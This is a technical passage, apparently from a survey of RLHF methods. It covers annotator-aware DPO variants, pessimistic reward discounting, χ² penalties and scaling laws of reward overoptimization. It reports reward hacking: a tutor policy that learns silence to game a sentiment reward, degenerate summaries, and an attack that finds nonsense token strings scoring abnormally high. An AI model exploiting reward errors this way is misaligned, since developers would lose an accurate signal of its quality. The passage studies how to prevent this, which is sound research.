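Raising β strengthens the push on a pair as long as β × shift is below about 1.28, and weakens it above that. The per-pair version of β-DPO can therefore weaken the push on both easy and hard pairs. If β₀ is 0.1, a is 0.2 and the running average gap is 1, a pair with a gap of 3 gets a β of 0.14, and its push falls by 56%. A pair with a gap of 0 gets a β of 0.08, and its push falls by 20%. Lee and colleagues suspect that the per-pair version failed because it gives too little weight to the confusing examples.

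Neither method uses information about the annotators. The gap depends on what the policy has learned so far, so a pair with a unanimous vote gets the same β as a pair with a split vote if the policy separates the two responses equally well in both pairs.

### A unanimous and a split comparison

Suppose all ten annotators prefer answer A to the question of which drug is safe to take with alcohol, and all call it much better. On the fiancé prompt, eight of ten prefer A, and all ten call the difference slight. Each comparison enters the dataset as a single label for A, with a strength of 3 for the drug question and 1 for the fiancé prompt.

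The table shows the push from each comparison, in units of β, at the start of training and when β × shift has reached 2. The noise scales are ½ for the drug question and 2 for the fiancé question, the most extreme values Khorasani and colleagues allow. β-DPO is applied to each pair, with a = 0.2 and a running average gap of 1. The last column shows where training would stop if the ten separate votes replaced the single fiancé label, starting from 50:50 with β = 1.

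| Method | Drug, start | Drug, later | Fiancé, start | Fiancé, later | Fiancé, final odds for A from separate votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 4:1 |
| Margin | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 8.6:1 |
| Loss multiplied by strength | 1.50 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 4:1 |
| Noise scale, advantage-only | 1.91 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 74:1 |
| Noise scale, whole-residual | 2.00 | 1.76 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 32:1 |
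| β-DPO | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 11.5:1 |

With a single label per comparison, all of these losses keep falling as the shift grows, so the methods change only the speed of training. If training stops early, the policy would move further on the drug question than on the fiancé question under every method except DPO and β-DPO. This is a form of proportionality, but it depends on when the developers stop training.

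When training uses the separate votes, the endpoint can also change, and in an unexpected direction. A margin doubles the final odds because it keeps the eight votes for A pushing after A has taken the lead, while the two dissenting votes are already pushing about as hard as they can. A high noise scale slows training on the fiancé prompt but moves its endpoint much further out. Under the model, an 80% vote despite heavy noise implies a larger true difference. If annotators were careless, this would be a sensible correction. With q at 2 and no margin, it would turn a 67% vote back into an 80% policy. If they instead disagreed about what a good sister or brother would do, the policy would become far more confident than they are.

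β-DPO, applied to each vote, also moves the endpoint further out than DPO does. As A takes the lead, the gap grows for the votes that favor A and turns negative for the dissenting ones, so the dissenting votes get an ever lower β and lose much of their push. With the same settings, a 60% vote leads to odds of 2.9:1 instead of 1.5:1. With a 95% vote, which takes DPO to 19:1, the majority is still pushing at about 55:1, where the dissenting votes' β reaches zero.

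### Should hard comparisons count for less?

Most of these weights favor clear comparisons. Critics object that a model already handles clear cases and has the most to learn from close ones. Llama 2's reward models were most accurate on pairs where annotators rated one response significantly better, and their accuracy fell steadily as the responses became more alike. Wu and colleagues' results also support the objection. Ordinary DPO won 50% of comparisons when 10% of its data came from the easier set and 29% when 40% did.

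A comparison can be hard because the difference is small or because annotators disagree about the winner. A small difference that everyone sees is worth learning from, while a single label on a disputed pair may be little better than chance. Wang and colleagues found that their best reward model's score fell from 93.7% to 92.7% when they added back the tenth of comparisons with the most widely spread ratings. Wu and colleagues got their best filtering results by dropping the fifth of pairs that had the strongest effect on training, which they believe were often mislabeled.

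This supports discounting disputed labels, but the experiments on stated strength give little evidence of how much to discount them. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar ratings for each pair, on a scale from −3 to 3 without a zero. They discarded pairs whose ratings lay more than 2 points apart or whose average rounded to zero. Annotators who disagreed about the winner could be within 2 points of each other only if they chose −1 and 1, and then the average would round to zero. The three annotators therefore agreed on the winner of every remaining comparison. Strength in these data measures only how much better a response is, so a method that did well on them has not been tested on split votes.

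Developers can also keep a disputed case and change what the model learns from it. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *AdaptEvo*, do this for content moderation, where a model applies written rules to a post and chooses a label. Four people reviewed each of 3,395 training cases, and they disagreed on 21% of them. The model's reward combines agreement with the final reviewer's label and a grade from another model for how well it gathered evidence and applied the rules:

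reward = α × label agreement + (1 − α) × process grade − penalties for misusing tools,

where α is 0.9 times a confidence score between 0 and 1. The confidence score reflects both agreement among the reviewers and another model's assessment of whether the rules and evidence support the label.

Suppose one attempt reaches the reviewer's label by poor reasoning (a process grade of 0.4), and another reasons well (0.9) but reaches a different label. At full confidence, the first attempt earns 0.94 and the second 0.09. At a confidence of 0.3, the first earns 0.56 and the second 0.66, so training favors the better reasoning. Confidence changes the reward itself, so it affects where training ends up as well as how fast it gets there.

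The table compares this rule with simpler ones on the same 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. The later test cases came from after the platform's rules changed.

| Training reward | Exact label, same period | Exact label, later period | Violation or not, later period |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 53.9% | 53.3% | 65.9% |
| Label only, all cases | 54.4% | 51.9% | 65.2% |
| Label only, high-confidence cases | 53.3% | 52.9% | 65.5% |
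| 20% label, 80% process | 55.6% | 54.8% | 65.8% |
| Mix set by confidence | 55.4% | 55.2% | 67.3% |

Dropping the doubtful cases gave mixed results, which fits the objection that they contain something useful. Keeping them and adding process grades worked better on the later cases. Most of the improvement in exact labels came from the process grades, since a fixed mix did nearly as well as one set by confidence. Setting the mix by confidence helped mainly in deciding whether a post broke the rules at all. But the scores measure agreement with one reviewer's label, so a better-reasoned answer on a disputed case could count as wrong.

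The approach also needs a second source of feedback that is reliable where the annotators are not. In one run with a simplified grading scheme, the average process grade rose to nearly 0.98 while the average reward for matching the reviewer's label fell from 0.62 to 0.46.

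## Conservative updating: discounting uncertain rewards

A reward model gives every response a single score, whether its training data contained thousands of similar responses or none. The weights and margins in the previous section apply only to comparisons that annotators made, so they offer no protection once the policy starts to write responses unlike the ones compared.

Supporters of *pessimism* lower a response's reward when the reward model is uncertain about it, then train the policy as usual. At the same β, the policy can therefore move further toward a response whose high score is based on plenty of data than toward one whose equally high score is mostly a guess.

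### How large the discount should be

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, replace the single score with a probability distribution p over the rewards a response might deserve. They then imagine an opponent who can swap p for a less favorable distribution Q but pays β for each nat of KL distance from p. The effective reward is the lowest total the opponent can reach:

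effective reward = minimum over Q of [average of r under Q + β × KL(Q ‖ p)].

The solution resembles the proof for the best policy. Let C be the average of exp(−r/β) under p, and define

worst(r) = p(r) × exp(−r/β) / C,

which shifts probability toward low rewards. Rewriting p in terms of this distribution turns the expression in brackets into

β × KL(Q ‖ worst) − β ln C.

As in that proof, the KL term can fall to zero but no lower, so the minimum is −β ln C. In full,

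effective reward = −β × ln(average of exp(−r/β)).

If p is a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s, the average of exp(−r/β) is exp(−m/β + s²/(2β²)), and the effective reward becomes

m − s²/(2β).

The table applies this to a response with a mean reward of 1 when β is 0.1. The last column gives the odds that the best policy produces this response rather than one whose reward is known to be 0, if both are equally likely under the reference model.

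| Standard deviation | Discount | Effective reward | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | about 22,000:1 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.95 | about 13,000:1 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.55 | about 245:1 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | −0.25 | about 1:12 |

The mean is the same in every row, but in the last one the policy moves away from the response.

The discount also changes the effect of β. With ordinary rewards, lowering β always moves the policy further toward the higher-scoring response. With discounted rewards, lowering β too far has the opposite effect, because the discount grows as β falls. For a standard deviation of 0.3, the odds of the higher-scoring response peak when β is 0.09. At 0.04 they are about 1:23, so a developer who lowered β that far to let the policy move further toward the response would instead move it away.

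This reversal happens because β controls both the penalty for moving the policy and the penalty on the opponent. Hahami and colleagues set the two penalties equal for simplicity and acknowledge that they could differ. The formula gives a default discount, but the derivation doesn't prove that the discount is the right size, and Hahami and colleagues ran no experiments to test it.

### Averaging, minimizing or penalizing an ensemble

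To use the formula, developers need an estimate of the uncertainty. They usually get one by training an *ensemble*, a set of reward models that learn from the same comparisons but with different random seeds or different random samples of the data. The less the comparisons establish about a response's value, the more the models' scores for it should differ.

Developers already had three rules for combining the scores: take the average, take the minimum, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the average. Hahami and colleagues show that all three are versions of their formula. A very high β penalizes the opponent so heavily for changing the probabilities that they stay the same, which gives the average. A β near zero lets the opponent put all the probability on the lowest score, which gives the minimum. If the scores follow a bell curve, the formula exactly equals the average minus 1/(2β)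 times the variance.

Suppose eight of ten reward models score a response 1 and the other two score it 0, so the average is 0.8 and the minimum is 0. The table compares the exact formula with the variance penalty.

| β | Exact effective reward | Average minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | −0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | −8.09 |

At a low β, the variance penalty gives a reward below every score in the ensemble, which no belief about these ten scores could justify. Yet Hahami and colleagues recommend the penalty as the default for small ensembles, because the exact formula becomes very sensitive to a single low score. If reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning very large errors are fairly common, they suggest looking at the lowest part of the distribution instead.

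A few models give only a rough estimate of the variance. With five, the typical error is about 71%, so the discount for the response with a standard deviation of 0.3 could easily come out at 0.13 or 0.77 instead of 0.45.

The scale of the rewards also matters. If the inflation from majority-vote labels tripled both the mean and the standard deviation, the discount would grow ninefold, and the effective reward would fall from 0.55 to −1.05. Hahami and colleagues recommend training reward models on soft labels with the Brier score as the loss, which should make the models' uncertainty estimates more accurate.

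Better calibration would not remove errors that all the models share. An ensemble can reveal where the comparisons don't settle which answer is better, but not where they consistently favor the wrong one. If annotators favor copied sentences, every reward model trained on their votes will learn to favor them too, so the spread will be small and the discount close to zero.

Plain Bayesian averaging, meanwhile, *raises* the reward of uncertain responses. If exp(r/β) is the likelihood, as in the Bayesian reading of the objective, averaging it over the possible rewards gives an effective reward of

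β × ln(average of exp(r/β)),

or m + s²/(2β) for a bell curve. The response with a standard deviation of 0.5 would count as 2.25 instead of −0.25.

Uncertainty alone doesn't determine whether to apply a discount or a bonus. A developer who trusted p completely and wanted the highest expected value of the standard objective would apply neither and use the mean. The case for a discount is that p may be wrong about unfamiliar responses, and that training favors responses whose scores are too high.

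Developers can discount uncertain rewards without training the policy. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) does this for *best-of-N* selection, in which a model writes N responses and the reward model picks one. The method subtracts a multiple of an uncertainty estimate from each response's score before choosing. The estimate should be small for responses typical of the model and large for atypical ones, so an unusual but excellent response would also lose points.

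### Discounting updates that could easily reverse

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, discount uncertain rewards using only one reward model. Their method, SignCert-PO, builds on a common form of reinforcement learning in which the policy writes a group of responses (eight in this paper) to each prompt. Each response's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, so an error that flips the sign makes a worse-than-average response more likely or a better-than-average one less likely.

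The method measures how much the reward model would have to change to flip that sign. A reward model first turns a response into a long list of numbers, its *features*, and then computes the score as a weighted sum of them. If those weights change by a total amount d (the length of the change as a vector), the advantage can change by at most d times the distance between the response's features and the group's average features. The smallest change that can flip the sign is therefore

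radius = |advantage| / distance from the group's average features.

SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by

weight = 1 − ε / radius,

where ε is how far the reward model's weights might be off. The result is the least favorable advantage that any reward model within that range would give. The table shows three responses from one group, with ε at 0.2.

| Advantage | Distance from average features | Radius | Weight | Adjusted advantage |
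|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.125 | −0.6 | −0.3 |

The first two responses have the same score, but the second loses most of its influence because its features are unusual. The third gets a negative weight, so training makes it less likely even though the reward model rates it above average. The researchers set ε in each batch so that a chosen share of responses, between 10% and 50%, falls below it, and the updates for all of those responses reverse direction in the same way.

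Each response also gets its own worst case, even if no single reward model could produce all these worst cases at once. Ono and colleagues acknowledge that this is more cautious than assuming one faulty reward model for the whole group. They chose it because a shared worst case would penalize reliable and unreliable responses equally.

The researchers tested the method using a stronger model in place of human judgment and trained the reward models on its preferences. The ensemble consisted of three smaller reward models, with a penalty for disagreement among them. The table shows how often the policies' responses beat reference responses.

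| Task and policy | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary training | Ensemble | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
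| Instructions, Qwen 2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 50.8% |

The ensemble did worse than ordinary training on all four summarization models and better on both instruction models. Using three full-sized reward models for Pythia 1B didn't help (5.9%). One of the ensemble policy's summaries consisted largely of the word "help". These are poor results for the best-known form of pessimism, although earlier experiments had found that ensembles reduce reward hacking.

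SignCert-PO made the largest difference for Pythia 1B, but much of that difference comes from when training stopped. Ordinary training reached 55.8% at its best point, before the policy deteriorated. A developer who could reliably spot that point would have gained most of the benefit without SignCert-PO's weights. In practice, the developer sees only the reward model's score, which keeps rising even as the policy gets worse.

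The radius also depends less on uncertainty than its derivation suggests. The responses with the lowest weights mostly had advantages close to zero, and their features were not especially unusual. When the researchers ignored the features and used only the size of the advantage, Pythia 1B still won 54.3% of the time. That version amounts to subtracting the same constant from the size of every advantage. It doesn't take into account how reliable the reward model is on a particular kind of response, but it still produced about 85% of the improvement over ordinary training.

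The researchers also varied β for Pythia 1B. At 0.001, true quality collapsed with and without the weights. At 0.005 and 0.01, SignCert-PO had a higher win rate and true reward than ordinary training with the same β. The method widened the range of β that worked, but it still needed a KL penalty.

Too much caution can lower the win rate. For the smaller Qwen model on summaries, raising the share of reversed updates from 10% to 50% kept the policy among familiar responses, where the reward model was more accurate (72% of comparisons right, up from 67%). But the policy missed better responses elsewhere, and its win rate fell from 66% to 54%.

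If pessimism corrects for thin evidence, it should help most when there are few comparisons. Pythia 1B's win rate did rise most, by 39 points, with the smallest dataset, which had 116,000 comparisons. With 5, 10 and 20 times as many, the best setting changed the win rate by +5, +23 and −8 points, each in a single run. The researchers say that the method does no harm when the reward model is already reliable. The 8-point drop isn't a clean test of this, because the reward model had started to overfit by then.

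### Training the reward model to be cautious

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, build the caution into the reward model itself. They first train it on comparisons in the usual way. Then they repeatedly sample up to 128 responses to a prompt from the supervised fine-tuned model, pick the one with the highest current reward, and adjust the reward model to make this quantity smaller:

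(average reward of the picked responses − average reward of reference responses) + a constant × loss on the comparisons.

The first part lowers the scores of whatever the reward model rates highest. The second part counteracts this when a high score is needed to explain the annotators' choices, so a high score falls unless the comparisons support it.

They trained a one-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts, using either the ordinary or the pessimistic reward model, with and without a KL penalty. A larger language model compared the resulting summaries with human-written ones.

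| Reward model | With KL penalty: win rate | KL distance (nats) | Without KL penalty: win rate | KL distance (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, the policy trained on the ordinary reward model became nearly useless, while the one trained on the pessimistic model did better than it had with one. The latter policy ended up 114 nats from the reference model, ten times as far as the penalized policies. A policy can evidently move a long way without getting worse if the reward is reliable where it ends up. Adding a KL penalty to an already cautious reward seems to have limited the policy's improvement.

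However, the improvement over standard practice is small. The ordinary reward model with a KL penalty came within 0.6 points of the best result. In direct comparisons with six other policies, the pessimistic policy won between 50.1% and 72.0% of the time. The gain was clearer on a second task, which was to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The score there rose from 91.8 with ordinary penalized training to 98.3. The same classifier supplied both the preferences and the scores for this task, so annotators' shared mistakes could not have affected the result.

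### Why KL distance may be too weak a penalty

The KL penalty is a crude form of pessimism, since it penalizes the policy for responses that the reference model rarely writes. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that it penalizes the rarest responses far too weakly.

Their argument concerns *coverage*. Suppose the comparisons are between responses sampled from the reference model. The reward model will then be accurate, on average, for responses the reference model often writes. How well that accuracy carries over to a policy π depends on

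coverage coefficient = average over the policy's responses of π(y) / ref(y).

The bound on the error in the policy's estimated reward grows with the square root of this coefficient, so the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the coefficient itself. KL distance averages only the logarithm of the same ratio.

The coefficient is 2 for a policy that always gives a response the reference model would write half the time, and a million for one that always gives a one-in-a-million response. By this bound, the second policy needs 500,000 times as many comparisons, although its KL distance is only 20 times as large (13.8 nats instead of 0.69).

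*χ² preference optimization* adds a penalty that grows with the ratio itself. (χ² divergence, a standard measure in statistics, equals the coverage coefficient up to a constant shift and scale.) In practice this takes a small change to DPO, replacing each ln(π(y)/ref(y)) in the loss with

π(y)/ref(y) + ln(π(y)/ref(y))

and clipping extreme values. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, a KL penalty allows the best policy to make a response up to 22,000 times as likely as before. With the added penalty, the limit is 11 times.

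Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four possible responses, two of them so rare that the data may well contain neither. If it contains neither, the reward model has no data to show which of the two is good. The table shows what happens if it rates the wrong one higher, in a version of their example with ten comparisons and β = 0.1.

| Response | True reward | Estimated reward | Reference model | Best policy, KL penalty | Best policy, χ² and KL penalties |
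|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common and decent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 6% | 72% |
| Rare and good | 1 | 0 | 5% | 0.004% | 0.2% |
| Rare and bad | 0 | 1 | 5% | 94% | 26% |
| Common and bad | 0 | 0 | 40% | 0.03% | 2% |
| Average true reward | | | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.36 |

Under the KL penalty, the policy almost always gives the bad response. A higher β helps, but the best value, around 0.6, yields only 0.34. The gap widens in larger versions of the example, which have more comparisons but correspondingly rarer responses.

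The theory also gives a rule for letting the policy move further when there is more feedback. A developer can set β in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons, without knowing in advance how well the data cover the best policy. With 100 times as many comparisons, β would fall to a tenth of its value, and the limit of 11 would rise to 101. But the rule gives only the rate at which β should shrink, because the constant of proportionality depends on quantities that developers don't know for a real language model.

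The guarantee assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can achieve the same guarantee for arbitrary preferences, which may be cyclic. The coverage coefficient also counts every rare response as uncertain, even one that closely resembles responses in the data and that the reward model could score accurately.

In experiments on Reddit summaries with Pythia 1B, the new loss mainly made the results less sensitive to the settings. The table shows win rates against a baseline, averaged over three runs.

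| β | Passes through the data | DPO | χ² preference optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% |

With a standard β and one pass, the two methods performed about equally well. Xu and colleagues also found similar results for the two methods on the same task (39.2% and 38.8%). The stronger penalty is useful protection for developers who can't tune β carefully, but these results give little reason to expect it to improve models when β is carefully tuned.

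Caution in one stage of training also doesn't necessarily make the next stage safe. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that policies held closer to the reference model while training on a fixed dataset can exploit the reward model more when they later train on their own new responses. This happens when those responses differ from the ones the reward model was built to judge. If this finding holds up, developers can't judge a cautious method only by the policy it produces at the end of that stage.

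### When the reference model is uncertain too

All of these methods still rely on it being safe to stay close to the reference model. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) question this in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*. Developers may trust the people whose text a model learned to imitate, but the model only approximates those people. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator can't rule out actions they would never take, so it has to give those actions some probability.

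The policy can exploit that probability. If the imitator gives an action one chance in a thousand, making it certain adds only 6.9 nats of KL distance. The distance would be infinite if it were measured from people who would never take the action. Cohen and colleagues prove that once something simple and unprecedented has happened, a policy can get nearly the highest possible reward while staying within a small KL distance of an idealized Bayesian imitator. More training data raises the safe KL limit extremely slowly.

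In a small experiment, the language model Mixtral was trained to play a teacher, with a reward for positive sentiment in a simulated student's replies. A strict penalty kept the policy within 20 nats of the original model over a whole conversation. The policy learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Switching to silence used up much of the 20 nats, but staying silent added very little. A judge model preferred the original model to the trained one 89% of the time.

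The proposed remedy is an imitator that uses every plausible model of the people it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. Where the models differ, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the system asks a person for help. A policy that stays close to this imitator is then, with high probability, at least as close to the people themselves. But when the remedy was proposed, nobody had a practical way to build such an imitator for language models. The remedy would also stop a policy from taking good actions that none of those people would have thought of.

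## Does distance from the starting model predict overoptimization?

Every rule that ties distance to evidence assumes that distance is worth controlling. If policies go wrong at unpredictable distances, even a well-calibrated limit controls the wrong quantity. The experiments described so far give mixed evidence. Xu and colleagues' policy moved 114 nats without getting worse, while Cohen and colleagues' policy learned to say nothing within 20 nats. In Ono and colleagues' runs, however, true quality collapsed at the lowest β and held up better at higher values.

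### A curve with a peak

To measure overoptimization, researchers need to know the true quality of a model's responses throughout training, which would take far too many human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters in place of human labelers. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses and used 90% of the pairs to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained a policy against each proxy, without a KL penalty, and tracked the policy's gold score.

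The gold score rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. With d as the square root of the KL distance, the curves fit the formula

true reward = d × (a − b × ln d),

where the starting policy has a reward of zero. Gao and colleagues call the two fitted constants α and β, but their β is not the KL coefficient. Larger proxies had a lower b, while a hardly changed.

The curve peaks where its slope, a − b − b × ln d, is zero, which means ln d = a/b − 1. Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.4. Then ln d is 1.5, d is about 4.5, and the best KL distance, d², is about 20 nats. If a modestly better reward model lowers b to 0.35, the best distance doubles to about 41 nats.

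A policy that misses the peak by a factor of two still gets most of the highest possible gain. If x is d divided by its best value, the policy gets x × (1 − ln x) of that gain, whatever a and b are. That is about 85% at half the best d and 61% at twice the best d.

| KL distance relative to the best | ¼ | ½ | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the highest possible gain | 85% | 95% | 100% | 92% | 61% | 0% |

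A developer who stops at 20 nats when 41 would be best loses about 5% of the gain. If the formula holds, tying distance to evidence is worthwhile only where the best distance varies by much more than a factor of two.

The formula can't be exactly right, because it implies an infinitely steep rise at the start. The version for best-of-N selection, d × (a − b × d), has passed a harder test. Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to 6 nats, and it correctly predicted results up to 10 nats, where the proxy picked the best of 60,000 responses.

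### What changes the curve, and what doesn't

Policies reached higher gold scores and overoptimized less when their reward models were trained on more comparisons. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxy reward models of every size did little better than chance. Four passes through 2,000 comparisons gave no improvement over one, but a single pass through 8,000 different comparisons did much better. This is direct evidence for one form of proportionality, since a policy can gain more from optimization when its reward model is trained on more feedback.

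The experiment provides no evidence about consistency, because the labels always favored the response with the higher gold-model score and so contained no noise or disagreement. A second label for the same pair would have matched the first, so the experiment also can't show whether ten judgments of one comparison justify more distance than one.

Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. Policies trained with different penalties followed the same curve of gold score against distance, and a higher penalty only made them settle at an earlier point on it. At a given distance, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. If it holds, a developer could tie the number of training steps to the evidence instead of β, and it would work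 just as well. However, Ackermann and colleagues got higher gold scores with reference resets, which suggests that the path can matter as well as the distance.

KL distance was also a poor way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning moved much farther than best-of-N selection, both to improve the gold score and to damage it. A policy can move far through changes unrelated to the reward, and a small, well-aimed change can alter its behavior a great deal. When the researchers plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead, the two methods looked much more alike. Within reinforcement learning, policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same distance. Distance is therefore informative once the method and the reward model are fixed, but a safe limit for one method can't be applied to another.

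Fresh feedback should allow a policy to move further from the starting model. If developers collect new comparisons and train a new reward model in each of k rounds, and d adds up across rounds, then under the formula the best total d and the highest gain are both k times their single-round values. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction.

### How fast should the limit grow?

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, look for the rate at which more comparisons justify more distance. In their model, the true rewards of responses are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation s. Two things then limit how much a policy can gain. Moving K nats can raise the average reward by at most s × √(2K). And M comparisons contain at most 2M responses, so the policy can't do better than pick the best of those. The highest of 2M draws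 from a bell curve lies about s × √(2 ln(2M)) above the average. Together,

gain ≤ s × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K reaches roughly ln(pM), moving further brings no more gain. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify only about 2.3 more nats.

This rate is much slower than the one Huang and colleagues derived for χ² preference optimization, where 100 times as many comparisons cut β to a tenth. With bell-curve rewards and p equal to 1, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons would lower the KL coefficient by only about 20%. The two rules don't contradict each other, because they involve different penalties and guarantees, but developers have no agreed rate to follow.

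The researchers trained Qwen3 proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a gold model with 70 billion parameters. They then used each proxy to choose among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest average gold score across the different numbers of responses. For the smallest proxy, the square root of ln M explained 99% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80% for √M and 57% for M. Plain ln M did almost as well as its square root. The pattern held when the researchers drew the labels at random from the Bradley–Terry model, which reversed 33.6% of them.

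These results support a slow increase, but they concern the height of the peak. The rule for distance comes from the theory, in which going too far does no harm. The proof uses a proxy that scores each response by its exact expected reward given the data, and optimizing such a proxy harder never lowers the expected true reward. Actual policies get worse because of errors that the theory leaves out. Aouad and colleagues added comparisons by adding prompts, with one label per pair, so M measures the breadth of the feedback rather than the number of people who judged each case. They trained no policies, and choosing among 8,192 responses corresponds to a distance of only 8 nats.

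### The same hump without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO also overoptimizes, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts with DPO, IPO and SLiC, a related method, using seven values of β for each. GPT-4 compared the results with human-written summaries. As KL distance increased, win rates rose and then fell. With low values of β, policies often did best after training on only a quarter of the data and then got worse.

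Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fit the win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL distance. A quadratic curve in d fit about as well as the formula, so these data support a rise and then a fall in win rate more strongly than they support the exact formula.

Distance from the starting model predicted the win rate better than the usual training statistics did. For DPO and SLiC, neither the loss nor the policy's accuracy at ranking pairs had much relation to the win rate. But the curve of win rate against distance differed between models and losses. The one-billion-parameter model moved furthest and started to overoptimize almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO hardly overoptimized. Penalizing long responses changed the curve but did not remove the decline in win rate, so the policies were exploiting more than a preference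 for length.

The experiments varied β and the size of the model, but not the number of comparisons or how much raters agreed on them. They show that DPO-style training also needs a limit on how far it moves the model, but not whether that limit should depend on the strength of the feedback.

### When a small distance is enough

Limits on distance rest on the idea that a policy close to its starting point can't go badly wrong. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that whether this holds depends on how common extreme errors in the reward are. (Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) They split the reward into true value plus an error. The error is *light-tailed* if the probability of larger values falls at least exponentially, as in a bell curve, and *heavy-tailed* if it falls more slowly.

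When errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value is light-tailed with no upper limit, the true value of the best policy grows without bound as the KL limit is loosened by letting β approach zero. When errors are heavy-tailed, for any reward and any KL limit, however small, some policy earns that reward within that limit. If true value is light-tailed, such a policy is hardly better than the starting model.

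A small example shows why. Suppose the reward overstates a response from the starting model by t or more with probability 1/t³, a heavy tail. A policy produces such responses with probability 1/t and otherwise behaves like the starting model. It gains at least t × 1/t = 1 in expected reward, whatever t is. The table shows how far this strategy moves the policy from the starting model, and how far it would move it if the probability were exp(−t), a light tail.

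| Size of the error, t | How often the policy exploits it | KL distance, heavy tail | KL distance, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.002 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00003 | 1.0 |

KL distance depends on the logarithm of how rare a response was under the starting model. With the heavy tail, that logarithm grows far more slowly than the error, so a policy can exploit larger errors less often and keep its KL distance close to zero. With the light tail, the same strategy keeps the KL distance near 1 nat, and even the most efficient way to gain 1 unit of reward requires 0.31 nats. In the last row of the heavy-tailed case, the policy still gives its usual answers 99.9999% of the time, so its average true value barely changes.

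The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may never find them. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary KL penalty, distance and reward would more likely grow together. They worry more about a fixed KL target, like the one Ziegler and colleagues' controller maintains. Once the reward is large, a policy that can't move further from the starting model gains more reward by making its rare exploits more extreme than by improving its usual answers.

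To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models. The first, based on Pythia 1.4B, scored 30,000 strings of random tokens, and the distribution of scores looked like a bell curve. So did the distribution of Starling 7B's scores on 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, though its scores on random strings were ambiguous. They also searched for strings that Starling would overrate. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would move the model 13 nats from its starting point and raise the expected reward by only about 0.02.

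This is reassuring about these two models, but a search covers a tiny part of all possible strings. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer attack that finds nonsensical token sequences with abnormally high rewards. Ordinary responses may therefore misrepresent the tail of the reward distribution.

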